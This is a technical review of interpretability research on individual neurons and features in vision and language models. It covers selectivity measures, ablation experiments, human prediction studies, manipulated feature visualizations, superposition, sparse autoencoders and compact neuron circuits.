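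Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, concluded that there are none. They recorded about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet while showing it 721,536 photographs that it classifies correctly, and applied several measures of selectivity to each unit. One unit in the sixth layer, fc6.1199, responds to Monarch butterflies:

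| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of Monarchs among the 60 strongest images | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activity | (Average for Monarchs − average for others) / (their sum) | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Monarchs above the best threshold + others below it − 1, as shares | 0.82 |
| Recall at the top 60 | Share of all Monarchs that are among the 60 | 0.05 |

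The first and last rows describe the same 60 images. Of these, 59 are Monarchs, so the images that excite the unit most strongly are almost always Monarchs. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so 95% of them excite the unit less strongly, and 72 do not excite it at all. The second measure uses only averages, so a score of 0.92 means that the average response to Monarchs is 24 times the average response to other images, but it does not show how much the responses to the two groups overlap.

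Informedness accounts for both misses and false alarms, but it measures misses as a share of the Monarchs and false alarms as a share of the other images, which are far more numerous. Suppose the best threshold lets through 90% of the Monarchs and 8% of the other images, for a score of 0.82. About 1,100 Monarchs and 57,600 other images would pass, so 98% of the images above the threshold would not be Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that the actual figure is above 99%, although their other figures for the unit imply slightly less.

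Gale and colleagues also set each unit's threshold high enough to eliminate false alarms, and the best unit then found only 8% of its category. They tested three units from GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that had the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus". On average, these units responded more to buses than to other things, but none reached a precision of 0.75, and one scored zero. This comparison is not quite fair to Network Dissection, which scores where in an image a unit fires, whereas Gale and colleagues used one label and one activation for the whole photograph.

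In the same year, Bau and colleagues presented unit 150 of their VGG-16 as an airplane detector. Its IoU is 0.09, and a threshold on its activation separates airplanes from other ImageNet categories with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it. The unit's informedness (twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1) is 0.71, lower than that of the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues reject. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes, so if both shares are 85.6%, about 99% of the images above the threshold belong to other categories.

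So the two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the unit is a detector. Gale and colleagues accept that this disagreement is partly about terminology. They suggest that a reasonable detector should have some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. That standard is fair for someone who wants to sort photographs with one unit. But the network can combine many units, so a unit whose activation multiplies the odds of an airplane several-fold is useful even if most of its activations are false alarms.

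Neither side's measures show whether a unit detects a combination of features. The butterfly unit might reliably respond to orange patches with black veins but look like a poor Monarch detector, because it would miss Monarchs whose wings are hidden and fire for other things with the same pattern. Gale and colleagues think it responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. Similarly, strong activations of the curve unit 3b:379 nearly always come from curves, but many images labelled as curves excite it weakly.

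### Shapes and colours in CLIP

*CoSy* (2024) notes that methods that compare outlines with activation maps are mainly suited to convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, information moves between patches, so a unit may fire at some distance from what it responds to. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) used synthetic images instead to study the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP often confuses prompts such as "a red square" and "a red circle".

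They drew 500 images with one to five objects each, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 images that excited it most and counted how often each shape, colour and position appeared. Neuron 563 in layer 16 favoured circles, squares and pink. Maps of its activity also showed strong responses to red and weak responses to triangles and blue objects. In images of a single object, it fired strongly if at least one of its preferred features was present.

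That description fits a union or a graded sum better than a conjunction. The counts alone could not have shown this, because a neuron that fired only for pink circles would also have many pink things and many circles among its top images. Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing the neuron's responses to a pink circle, a blue circle, a pink triangle and a blue triangle. The recorded neurons are also outputs of the last linear step in each block and have no threshold of their own, so any conjunction in them must come from earlier units.

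Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues regard such neurons as proof of superposition and a likely cause of CLIP's confusions. In support, they report that pairs of features with more superposition tend to lie closer together in CLIP's final output and to cause more errors, though they call the correlation weak. Their measure of superposition adds up how strongly the neurons favour each of the two features, so a pair can score high even if no neuron responds to both. For example, if 500 neurons respond only to red and another 500 only to squares, the total is the same as if all 1,000 responded equally to both.

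## Removing units and predicting their responses

A unit that fires for cars may not affect the network's answer, because later layers may give its output little weight. Matching units to labels shows only what they respond to, so researchers test whether the network uses a unit by removing it and measuring what changes. They have also tested how well people understand single units by asking them to predict which of two new images will activate a unit more.

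### Switching units off

In ablation, researchers remove a unit by holding its output at a fixed value, usually zero, for every image and leaving the rest of the network alone. In a convolutional network, they do this at every position in the image.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units are also the most important. They scored selectivity by class-conditional mean activity, the comparison of average responses on which Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit scored 0.92. Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time from three image classifiers and measured how much the error on new images grew:

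| Network | Selectivity and damage |
|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, handwritten digits | Rank correlation of 0.095 |
| 11 layers, small photographs in ten categories | Rank correlation of −0.428 |
| 50 layers, ImageNet | Selective units no more damaging than others |

In the first network, many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the second, more selective units tended to have less effect, though nearly all of that trend came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them, for example with optimized images, may be misleading.

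They also found that networks that depend heavily on single units do worse on new images. Among 200 networks with the same design and training data, the five most accurate on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five least accurate. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activity, made networks better at withstanding the removal of units and made their units less selective.

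However, the overall error is a poor measure of importance for a unit that rarely fires. If a unit outputs zero on 98% of images, holding it at zero can change the network's answers on at most the other 2%. A conjunction detector will usually look unimportant by this measure, even if the network relies on it whenever it fires.

The selectivity score also measures selectivity for whole categories, not features. A unit that responds only to wheels would score low because cars, buses and bicycles all excite it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not extend to it.

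### One category at a time

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affects accuracy on each category. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each category makes up 1/365 of the test, so these two losses lower overall accuracy by (23 + 15)/365 = 0.10 points.

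Removing a unit that detects waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit most reduced accuracy on categories in which wheels are an important part. For more than half of the units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category. With 365 categories, removing even a useless unit will usually lower accuracy in at least one of them by chance. But chance should produce gains as well as losses, and the largest gains were slight, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the large losses.

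Removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more in the category most affected. Zhou and colleagues therefore confirmed the earlier finding about overall accuracy but rejected the inference that selective units are unimportant.

Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16, which has 512 units. They measured how well the network could distinguish one kind of scene from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees:

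| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units thus support most of the network's ability to recognize ski resorts. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the units were not chosen because they happened to matter for the test images. The pattern held for the other scenes, where removing the 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average.

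These units also matter for scenes other than ski resorts. Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all scenes by 0.7 points, while losing a single category completely would lower it by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a label were important to many kinds of scene. This makes sense for a snow detector, which would score poorly on selectivity for a single category.

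### What an ablation reveals about a combination

The damage from removing a unit depends on how later layers combine it with other units. Suppose that two units, u₁ and u₂, both output 1 for some image, and a later unit combines them in one of three ways:

| Later unit | Nothing removed | u₁ removed | u₂ removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: max(u₁, u₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
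| Graded: (u₁ + u₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Needs both: ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, removing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though the output depends entirely on the pair. In the last row, each unit appears to be responsible for the whole output.

This is the four-condition test, carried out inside the network instead of on the image. It shows whether the *later* unit needs both inputs, but not what u₁ itself needs. If deleting the car unit in mixed4c made the network misclassify cars, that would show that the network uses the unit, but not whether the unit needs both wheels and windows. To test that, an experimenter would have to remove the wheel and window detectors in the previous layer, separately and together, and record the car unit's response.

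The ski resort results can be read this way, with accuracy as the output. In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) report that removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. That is roughly half the loss from removing all four units, which fits a graded sum better than a strict requirement for snow, mountains, houses and trees together. But accuracy is an average over many photographs, and the network may need the snow unit for only some of them.

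Training with dropout, which silences a random share of the units at each step, can create backup units because it encourages a network to copy the same information into several units. Morcos and colleagues point out that the network needs only enough copies to keep working when dropout removes that share. When they trained networks on random labels with dropout, accuracy held up until they had removed about the same share of units as dropout had silenced during training, then fell steeply.

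Testing every combination of units for backups soon becomes impractical, since 512 units form 130,816 pairs. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) samples many sets of units to remove, favouring sets whose removal leaves the network able to do its task. It weights each set by the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), so a set that leaves 95% accuracy counts 19 times as much as one that leaves 50%. The favoured sets would rarely include both of two units that back each other up, but would often include two useless units.

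Recent experiments give mixed results for single features and small groups. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an aircraft classifier, one at a time, and tested each on the 50 images that activated it most. The classifier's answer never changed. Blurring the images, which disturbs many features at once, had a much larger effect, as one would expect if several features carry overlapping evidence.

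*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studies a network that reconstructs images from incomplete ones. In this network, 36 neurons respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise. Restoring those neurons to the values they have without the noise did not improve the reconstruction. Neurons can therefore respond to a change in the image without causing the errors that come with it.

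By contrast, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing neurons specific to a class of sound from an audio network harmed recognition of that class more than removing random neurons did. Removing these neurons also improved accuracy on country and pop music, perhaps because the network had relied too much on them.

How researchers select the units may explain some of these differences. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) grouped units in a vision transformer either by how active they were together or by how much they contributed to the output. Removing the contribution-based groups did damage more specific to the intended category than removing the activity-based groups.

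### Drawing trees and doors

Bau and colleagues also removed units from image generators, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. They used generators trained to imitate photographs of kitchens and of churches. A unit in a generator may help to produce a tree, but it cannot detect one in the picture because it is active before the picture exists.

Researchers found the 20 units in one layer of the church generator whose activity best matched the position of trees, and switched those units off. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed much the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. The 20 units therefore help to draw trees, but other units must have produced the trees that remained.

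Switching units *on* gave a result closer to a conjunction. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units that best matched doors and set them to a high level at a chosen position. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, and their size and style suited the building. The same intervention almost never produced a door in a tree or the sky. To produce a door, the later layers therefore need both active door units and suitable surroundings, so they compute something like "door units active AND part of a building".

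A unit's activation can also predict an object well without the unit being needed to produce it. In the kitchen generator, thresholding one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet the generator often produced large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units could probably produce them too.

### Guessing which photograph excites a unit

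If people understand what a unit detects, they should be able to predict how it responds to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this for units in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs would excite it more.

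People were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider: 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. People familiar with such networks did no better than others, and accuracy was not significantly higher for units that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations.

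Optimized images are supposed to leave out things that merely accompany a feature. But a person who confuses these things with the feature can still answer correctly in this task. Someone who believes that the curve unit 3b:379 detects clocks will correctly choose a photograph of a clock over one of a blank wall. The task was also as easy as possible because one new photograph came from the top of the unit's range of responses and the other from the bottom. Borowski and colleagues describe their figures as an upper limit on how helpful the images are.

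### Hiding part of the photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the test more demanding. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the image. They placed one patch where it lowered the unit's activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

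In this test, people were right about 67% of the time with optimized images, 66–67% with photographs or other examples, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants, so inattention does not explain the low scores.

People may have understood some units better than these averages suggest. Accuracy varied widely between units and tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects. All the patches were also the same size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered.

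People could score perfectly without knowing whether a unit needs a combination. Suppose one patch hides a car's only visible wheel and the other hides some sky. A person should choose the copy with the wheel visible whether the unit needs both a wheel and a window or merely responds more strongly when both are there. To separate these cases, the experimenter would have to hide the wheel, the window and then both, and ask people to predict how far the activation falls each time. Those three photographs and the original could also be used to test the unit directly, without human judgement.

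### Older and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the easier task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs, and others on 400 million captioned images.

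People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, but ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored below InceptionV1, the oldest network in the comparison. Photographs were again more helpful than optimized images. These results give no sign that larger networks are easier to understand, even though they might have room for a separate unit for each feature.

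The scores fell sharply when the new photographs were less extreme. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the strongest photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and made a similar change to the weakest. This small change brought people who saw optimized images close to guessing. People also did much worse when the examples were photographs. They had therefore learned what a unit's strongest responses look like, but not how it responds to weaker matches. For a unit that detects a combination, the weaker matches are the important ones because they include images with only some of the parts.

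Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether people can more easily identify what activates units that fire rarely, and found no meaningful relationship.

More recent networks do not reverse this trend. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and Goetschalckx, 2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people to features of six vision transformers. Participants predicted *where* in a new image a feature would be active and described what it represents. They understood the features of the four general-purpose models, which included CLIP and DINOv3, less well than those of networks of the same size trained on labelled categories. How well people understood a network's features did not correlate with its performance on any task the study examined.

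Better visualizations may help people predict a unit's responses. *VITAL* (2025) reported that, in a study with 58 people, its optimized images were easier to describe and to match with photographs than images from earlier methods. However, recognizing what an image shows is easier than predicting how a unit will respond to a partial match.

### When an optimized image misleads

An optimized image can also be wrong about ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that a unit would respond to feathers in photographs while its optimized image showed a doughnut. They exploited the fact that optimization starts from random noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. A small added network, E, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by optimization. If F is the original feather unit, D is the doughnut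 unit and k is a large constant, the new unit A computes

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During optimization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The circuit is a union of two conjunctions, "doughnut AND NOT photograph" and "feather AND photograph". Geirhos and colleagues used it to rearrange the optimized images of the whole last layer, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the optimized images showed the Mona Lisa.

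A second method uses a threshold. Optimized images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units with biases so negative that no photograph could make them fire. During optimization, these extra units did fire, and they determined the resulting image. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same optimized image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

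Someone has to build such a circuit deliberately, so these experiments do not show that ordinary networks contain one. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared the activity from a category's optimized image with the activity from photographs of the same category. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the two were no more alike than the activity from photographs of unrelated categories, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

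This is a serious problem for using the optimized image of a category to explain how the network recognizes that category. It is less clear how far the problem applies to a curve unit, because the comparison covered only units in the last layer, and an image optimized for a unit in mixed3b passes through far fewer layers before reaching it.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest is rarely enough to predict its other values, even if the function is known to be convex or never to decrease as its inputs grow. For example, a strict conjunction, a graded template and a pure union can all be highest when both parts are fully present and lowest when both are absent, so the same optimized image would fit all three.

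### Other sources of evidence

The usual reply is that researchers can check optimized images against photographs, drawn stimuli and weights, and a trick that fools one check may not fool the others. In the altered InceptionV1, the photographs that excite unit A most would show feathers, which would contradict the doughnut in the optimized image. Anyone who read the unit's weights would find the added circuit. Drawings would be a less certain check, because the result would depend on whether E treats a drawing as a photograph.

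Geirhos and colleagues accept part of this reply. They recommend using optimized images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods, such as examples from the dataset. They add that photographs are not a complete safeguard, because a network can be manipulated so that the ones producing the strongest responses are also misleading.

The checks are also less independent than they seem, because Voss and colleagues used optimized images to label the units in their grids of weights. The evidence for the curve units is stronger, because Cammarata and colleagues measured their responses to arcs and angles that were drawn, not optimized.

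## Whether the detector is a single neuron or a direction

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its activation alone is not enough for a researcher or a later layer to distinguish which of the three is in the image. Its incoming weights combine evidence for all three, so someone reading them might mistake them for a template of a single strange object. Removing the unit could reduce accuracy on both cats and cars.

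Olah and colleagues regard such units as a major obstacle to explaining networks one neuron at a time. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations and treat a single neuron as a special case. If a network represents "car front" by a pattern of activity across several units, the detector to study is a weighted sum of those units, and 4e:55 is only one term in it.

### Mixed units and superposition

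Superposition is one possible explanation for the observation that 4e:55 responds to unrelated things. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of language models, that a single neuron is enough to demonstrate polysemanticity. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, so demonstrating it requires finding more features than the layer has units.

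A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. Suppose two units carry two features, A and B, with u₁ = 2A + B and u₂ = A + 2B. Both units respond to both features, but (2u₁ − u₂)/3 recovers A exactly and (2u₂ − u₁)/3 recovers B. Neither feature is aligned with a single unit, but the two units provide enough dimensions to represent both features separately.

Now suppose two units carry three features, with u₁ = cat + car and u₂ = dog + car. If each feature is 0 or 1 and no two occur together, a later layer can still read all three:

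- cat = ReLU(u₁ − u₂)
- dog = ReLU(u₂ − u₁)
- car = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

This is superposition, and a car is represented by the conjunction of the two units, with both outputting 1. An image with both a cat and a dog produces the same output, so the code can't distinguish it from an image of a car.

Superposition also doesn't require features to be spread over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together, the neurons represent 200 features, each on a single neuron, and the surrounding text shows which of a neuron's two features is present.

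The fact that 4e:55 responds to three kinds of input therefore does not establish that its layer is in superposition. The car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over dog units is more suggestive of superposition, because the network had already separated cars from dogs. Whether inputs are "unrelated" is also a matter of judgement. Gurnee and colleagues would call a neuron polysemantic if it fired for dice and poetry, but not if it fired for knives, forks and spoons, and they admit that the distinction is subjective.

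### Training a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the recorded activations of one layer. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives a standard version. For a layer of N units with activations x, the autoencoder computes D feature activations z, where D is larger than N, and uses them to rebuild x:

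z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Each d is a learned direction across the N units, and each z is the strength of that direction in the current activations. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, increases the loss in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and λ controls by how much. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy a ReLU layer perfectly by giving each neuron its own feature, which would reveal nothing new.

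The penalty also acts as a threshold that hides weak responses. If one feature of strength s is present and its direction has length 1, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero when s is below λ/2. A direction that responds weakly to half of a pattern may therefore appear not to respond to that half after the autoencoder has processed it, so a graded template can look more like a strict conjunction.

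### Curve features between the neurons

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five early layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b. The ratio of learned features to units ranged from two in conv2d0 to eight in the branches studied in mixed3a and mixed3b. The penalty λ ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and training used 5 billion activation vectors, counting repeats. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to their activity. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the branch with five-by-five convolutions, where the curve neurons are concentrated.

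Gorton then tested the learned features with drawn arcs, as Cammarata and colleagues had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to intermediate orientations that no curve neuron responds to. The plots give the responses in standard deviations, so they show which orientations a feature responds to, but not whether it responds more strongly than a neuron.

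Other features separated patterns that a single neuron responds to together. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Unit 44 in conv2d1, which researchers had been unable to categorize, split into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Gorton checked images from ten levels of each feature's activation, which guards against labels that fit only the strongest responses.

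The most detailed example is a neuron in mixed3b that responds to curves at two very different orientations. An autoencoder decomposed it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. The maximum activation fell for the double-curve feature and rose for the two single-curve features. This is consistent with the third feature being an error, but it also shows that the features depend on the penalty the researcher chooses.

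Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents examples instead of a systematic survey. The paper shows some of the new curve detectors but does not count them all or test whether later layers use them.

### Deeper layers

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the approach to layers mixed4a through mixed4e. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had units. It kept the 32 most active features for each activation vector and set the others to zero, which limits how many features are active without a penalty on their strength.

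Mixed4b has features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Bozoukov traced both to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which resembles the union of dog heads that Olah and colleagues had found in single neurons. To trace a connection, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most related to a feature and looked for the vector in the next layer that changed most. This is better evidence of a connection than similar-looking images, but the removed vector may also carry other features, and removing those could cause part of the change.

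Features in these layers are often spread across each layer's parallel branches. For example, only about 40% of the animal-face feature's length comes from neurons in the five-by-five branch. An autoencoder trained on only one branch, as Gorton's were in mixed3a and mixed3b, could therefore miss part of a feature. Bozoukov also reports examples instead of a full survey, and does not examine 4e:55, although one of the autoencoders covers its layer.

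### One circle or many directions

*Structuring Sparsity* disputes describing the curves by either neurons or autoencoder features. It argues that the network represents orientation as one continuous quantity, which a sparse autoencoder splits into separate features because each feature is a single direction. The number of curve features would then be a result of the method rather than a property of the network.

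It instead proposes grouping directions into blocks. Only a few blocks may be active for each input, but the directions inside an active block can take any values. The overall activity of a block shows whether its concept is present, and the values inside show which version. In InceptionV1, a single block of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation.

As a drawn curve turns through 360°, the block's activity traces a closed loop. *Structuring Sparsity* splits this loop into components that repeat once, twice and three times per turn, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second component is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180°, so a neuron that takes its input from this component will respond to both. This could explain the early curve units that have an "echo", a second response 180° from the first.

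However, a population of separate detectors also produces a loop. In a simple example, many identical units are spaced evenly around the circle, and each outputs ReLU(cos(θ − θ₀) − 0.5), where θ is the curve's orientation and θ₀ is the orientation at which the unit responds most strongly. Each unit fires only when θ is within 60° of θ₀. As θ turns through a full circle, the units' joint activity traces a closed loop, with 61%, 30% and 8% of the variation in the first three components. The loop in InceptionV1 therefore shows that the curve features are related, but it is compatible with neurons that each detect one range of orientations.

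The analysis of curves is statistical, with no intervention on InceptionV1. *Structuring Sparsity* did intervene on SDXL, an image generator, where moving within one block produced different versions of a pretzel. In an artificial test with known shapes, blocks explained 93–97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder, but the test data were built on the assumption that blocks are designed for.

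Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need several dimensions and found some in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They count a feature as irreducible only if it cannot be split into parts that are independent or never occur together. The orientation of a curve passes this test if its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

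### Pairs of words in language models

Combinations are easier to define in text than in photographs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Social" and "security" are separate tokens, but together they have a meaning that neither has alone. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such pairs and looked for neurons that detect them in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

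For each pair, they compared text containing both tokens with text in which a different token replaced the first or the second. These are three of the four conditions for testing a conjunction. To find the relevant neurons, they trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers limited to a few neurons. Many single neurons distinguished the pair from either token alone almost perfectly.

When the researchers ran the same neurons on much more text, they found that each also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron that fires for "prime factors" also fires for part of "International Coven". In a second search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest examples had another cause, a piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The activity of one such neuron therefore gives little information about which phrase is present.

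Several neurons that respond to the same combination give much stronger evidence of it together than one does alone, provided that the other inputs that activate them differ. Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three neurons from one layer, and the sum separated "social security" nearly perfectly from all other token combinations that they observed, although each neuron could fire more strongly for something else. Hänni and colleagues' hand-built layers similarly read out pairs of inputs by averaging over shared units.

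A simple calculation shows why this works. Suppose each neuron always fires for "social security", which ends at one token in 100,000, and also fires at 1% of other tokens, independently of the other neurons:

| Neurons that must all fire | False alarms per 100,000 tokens | Share of firings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 10 | 9% |
| Three | 0.1 | 91% |

Gurnee and colleagues explain that pairs of words are well suited to superposition partly because they exclude one another. Only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so "social security" and "prime factors" never occur at the same place. The network only has to distinguish between phrases, not represent two at once. For independent features that each occur with a small probability p, interference when only one is present grows in proportion to p, and interference in the harder case, when both are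 present, grows only with p².

Second, a pair is binary, either present or absent. With a continuous feature, such as the height of an object, a weak value of the right feature could look like strong interference from a wrong one. Third, a pair has a sharp decision boundary. A neuron needs only the previous and current tokens to detect the pair, so its response to the complete pair can be well separated from its responses to incomplete ones. Whether a text is in French depends on many small clues, so there is no such gap.

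The same models do seem to have dedicated neurons for features of the second kind. One neuron in the smallest model fires for French text, and holding it at zero raised the model's loss on French by 8% while hardly affecting other text. In the largest model, the equivalent increase was only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they cannot prove any neuron has just one meaning, because it may also respond to something too rare to appear in any sample.

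In their study of word pairs, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that neurons in superposition would have large input weights and strongly negative biases, and found that pattern mostly in early layers. But a neuron dedicated to one pair would also need a negative bias to set its threshold, so the pattern is better evidence of conjunctions than of superposition. The activations of the 50 best neurons for each pair predicted it better than those of the 50 best random directions in the same layer, so neurons are not an arbitrary way of describing the layer, even when they are polysemantic.

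Sparse autoencoders produce purer features than neurons in language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. Another model wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict new activations, and the features were significantly easier to interpret. But the features are still not completely pure. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measured how often different concepts share their 80 most active units. On one parts-of-speech dataset, the overlap fell from about 38% in the original model to 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 features.

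### Compact circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether researchers need autoencoders to explain what a model does on a particular task. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, and asked how few neurons could account for its choice of verb, which should be "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Their score is the model's output for the right verb minus its output for the wrong one.

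The method first estimates how much each neuron contributes to this score. It multiplies the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on the score. To calculate that effect, Arora and colleagues freeze the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the sentence. In SiLU, for instance, they treat the factor that multiplies the pre-activation as a constant. They call the method RelP.

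They then keep the neurons with the largest contributions, replace the others with their average activations, and run the original model. Faithfulness is the share of the score that survives:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

Here "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula after removing the circuit, so a good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0. On four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs to select neurons and 40 to test them, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to both targets. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

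Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they measured different values as the neurons. In each transformer block, the neurons apply their nonlinearity, and a matrix then mixes their outputs. Arora and colleagues used the activations from before this mixing, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the mixed outputs did. Gurnee and colleagues used the same activations for the same reason.

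Their second example comes closer to a conjunction. A version of the model trained for conversation answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons, after the researchers excluded 12 by hand. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling a single neuron from the capital group could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. So the answer "Austin" depends on both the state and the request for a capital. The individual neurons are less specific than the groups. For example, one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

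These results conflict with those of Gurnee and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Arora and colleagues show that few neurons matter for a narrow task, which is possible even if each of those neurons has many other meanings in other text. For example, the three neurons for "social security" would make a very small circuit on sentences about pensions. Hand-picked neurons with clear descriptions are also consistent with the finding that random neurons are hard to interpret.

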